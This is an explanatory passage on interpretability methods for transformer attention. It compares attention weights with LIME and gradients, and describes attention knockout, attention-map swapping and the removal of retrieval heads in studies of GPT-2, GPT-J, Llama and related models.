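The first term comes from the word's value and the second from its key, because changing the word also changes how much attention it gets. Both are proportional to the attention weight, which explains why weights and gradients correlate somewhat in shallow models. But both also depend on u, which an attention map doesn't show.

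LIME is a common method for explaining a prediction without looking inside the model. It replaces random words with an "unknown" token, records the outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. For long texts, Lopardo and colleagues showed that a word's LIME score in this classifier is approximately:

3/2 × (w_t u · v_t − w′_t u · v′_t)

Here, w′_t and v′_t are the weight and value at the same position if the text consisted of unknown tokens. Suppose a word has a weight of 0.4 and u · v_t is −2, while an unknown token would contribute nothing. The LIME score is −1.2, so the word counts against a positive classification, but the attention map shows only the weight of 0.4. If u · v_t were 0, the LIME score would also be 0, whatever the weight.

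In one film review, "popular" ranked as the most important word by attention weight, but not by any of the other methods. Only LIME and one version of the gradient showed that "questionable" counted against the film. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that such methods give more useful explanations than attention weights. Their conclusion is well supported for this classifier, where the product w_t u · v_t is exactly what a position adds to the prediction. It doesn't show that LIME or gradients are faithful in deep models, where the formulas no longer hold.

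Attention weights may differ little between a model's successes and failures. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word, which language models sometimes disobey. Among the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These weights are averaged over heads and layers, so a few decisive heads could have differed without noticeably changing the averages. Finding such heads requires an intervention.

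### Blocking attention between chosen positions

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) introduced attention knockout, which prevents one position from attending to another. It sets the score between them to minus infinity before the softmax, so the weight becomes exactly 0. The researchers blocked all heads in several neighbouring layers at once, because otherwise the same information might pass between the positions one layer later.

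The experiment used two models, a 48-layer version of GPT-2 and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers. Each model was tested on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Blocking the last position's attention to the subject, "Beats Music", in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered that probability by 35 to 45 percent. The last position therefore seems to collect information about the relation, "is owned by", before information about the subject.

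Knockout doesn't show what information the blocked attention would have carried. To find out, Geva and colleagues converted the vector at the subject's last token into a list of its 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In the upper layers, close to half of these words were related to the subject, compared with at most 29 percent when the researchers used the original token vectors. When an attention map shows a line from "by" to "Music", the information passed between them can therefore include facts about the company that appear nowhere in the text.

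Geva and colleagues also cancelled the outputs of whole MLPs or attention layers at the subject's last token, and found that early MLPs were the main source of the added facts. This may be different in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) blocked the outputs of both kinds of layer in Qwen and DeepSeek models. In the Qwen-based models, early attention layers contributed more to recall at that position than the MLPs did. The two studies measured different quantities, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason to test a mechanism found in GPT-2 before assuming that other models use it.

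A large effect from knockout shows that the prediction depends on direct attention between those positions in those layers. But part of the effect can come from the softmax, which redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining positions. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.8 and two other positions 0.1 each. Blocking the subject raises each of the others to 0.5, so the head writes five times as much information from them. This unusual output could harm the prediction, as could the loss of information from the subject. Blocking a similar amount of attention to unrelated positions would help separate these two effects.

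A large effect from knockout is better evidence that a route matters than a small effect is that it doesn't. When the effect is small, information about the subject may already have reached a third position in an earlier layer, and the last position can still read it from there. Other heads in later layers may also compensate.

### Replacing one map with another

An alternative to blocking attention is to replace a head's attention weights with those it produced on a different text, while leaving its values unchanged. This separates two effects of changing a word, the head attending to different positions and the head receiving different values from the same positions.

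In the earlier example, Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, so the answer is "Mary". In a second version, Mary gives the drink and the answer is "John". Suppose a name mover head raises each name's score by 10 times its attention weight on that name. If its weights in the original sentence are 0.6 on "Mary" and 0.1 on "John", it favours "Mary" by 5. Replacing them with the weights from the second version, 0.1 on "Mary" and 0.6 on "John", makes it favour "John" by 5, even though the value vectors still come from the original sentence.

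If the model's answer changed too, that would show these heads can decide between the names by where they attend. The opposite exchange, with the original weights and the values from the second version, should do little, because both texts have the same names in the same places. Wang and colleagues ran a path-patching experiment in GPT-2 small that was close to the first exchange. They altered only the name movers' queries, so the attention shifted between the names while the information at the names stayed the same.

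Copying attention weights from one text to another works best when the two texts match position by position. If one has an extra word, the copied weights may fall on the wrong tokens. Even when the texts match, the copied weights and the original values may form a combination that the model never produces by itself, in which case a strange output shows little about how the model normally works. Jain and Wallace's shuffled weights have this problem in an extreme form. If the output doesn't change, the weights may not matter, backup heads may have restored the answer, or the information may have reached the output by another route.

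### Removing heads chosen by their maps

Research on long texts shows how attention maps can lead to a mechanism. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads that copy information from a long text into an answer. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text. In one example, the hidden sentence described eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to enjoy a sunny day in San Francisco.

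Wu and colleagues hid a sentence in a text and checked, for each token the model wrote, which position a head attended to most. A head counts as copying if that position is inside the hidden sentence and holds the token the model is writing. A head's retrieval score is the share of the hidden sentence's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies 9 of 10 tokens scores 0.9. They averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the sentence at different depths.

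In models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families, only about 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, and 45 to 73 percent scored 0. Further training for longer texts or for conversation left the scores largely unchanged, with a correlation above 0.8 between a base model's scores and those of the models trained from it.

This selection requires a match with the model's output as well as the attention map. But it is still only an observation, so Wu and colleagues tested it by removing heads. Removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered every model's score on a new set of needle tests to below 50. Removing 50 random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluent sentences but invented the answer, for example by recommending a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

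Removing retrieval heads also hurt performance outside artificial tests. On questions about recent news articles, the F1 score fell by 9.2 percent in one setting and 23.1 percent in another, while removing random heads made no significant difference.

Removing only the strongest heads usually left part of the answer intact. The answer might include the sandwich but omit the park, because weaker heads had copied some of the words. Testing heads one at a time would therefore understate their importance. The attention maps also helped explain failures in the intact models. When a model invented an answer, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When it copied the wrong passage, they were active but attended to the wrong place.

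Wu and colleagues also tested whether retrieval heads matter for reasoning. They gave Mistral-7B-Instruct questions from three collections, including school mathematics and general knowledge. Removing the heads made little difference when the model had to answer immediately, but performance fell significantly when it wrote out its reasoning first. The errors suggested that it had lost access to information in the question. A model that writes a long chain of reasoning has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps, so retrieval heads may be important in current reasoning models too. Mistral-7B is older and much smaller than those models, though, so its results can't show how large the effect would be in them.

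These experiments show that the selected heads, as a group, are necessary for much of the copying. They don't show how the heads find the right sentence, and the retrieval score would miss an earlier head that marks the sentence without copying it. Setting a head's output to zero may also disturb later layers in ways unrelated to copying. The comparison with random heads only partly addresses this concern, because random heads may have smaller outputs. A stricter comparison would remove heads whose outputs are equally large but whose retrieval scores are low.

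*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses the same copying criterion to identify retrieval heads, and aims to improve language models' performance on long texts.

### When a map is a good first guide

Induction heads are another case in which a visible pattern led researchers to a mechanism, which they confirmed, at least in small models, by removing the heads. Like the retrieval score, the pattern predicts something about the output, in this case the next token, whereas a link between a verb and its subject on a single attention map does not.

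The pattern should also hold across many varied texts, including texts that could disprove it. Repeated random tokens provided such a test for induction heads. Texts in which the previous word is not an adjective would have been enough to test the supposed adjective finder in GPT-2.

Before relying on a large attention weight, an analyst should check the vector it multiplies. This rules out most attention sinks and shows whether the head writes the property in question. It also helps to replace the head's weights with equal ones, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's first test. If the output stays the same, either the exact weights don't matter or something else compensates, and the attention map is a poor starting point.

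What the head reads at a position also needs a separate test after the first layer, as the facts at "Iron Man" show. Studying one model is enough to show how that model works, but a claim about how transformers in general solve a task needs several models trained from different starting points. Wen and colleagues' 40 models all learned to close brackets, but an attention map from any one of them would have been a bad guide to the others.
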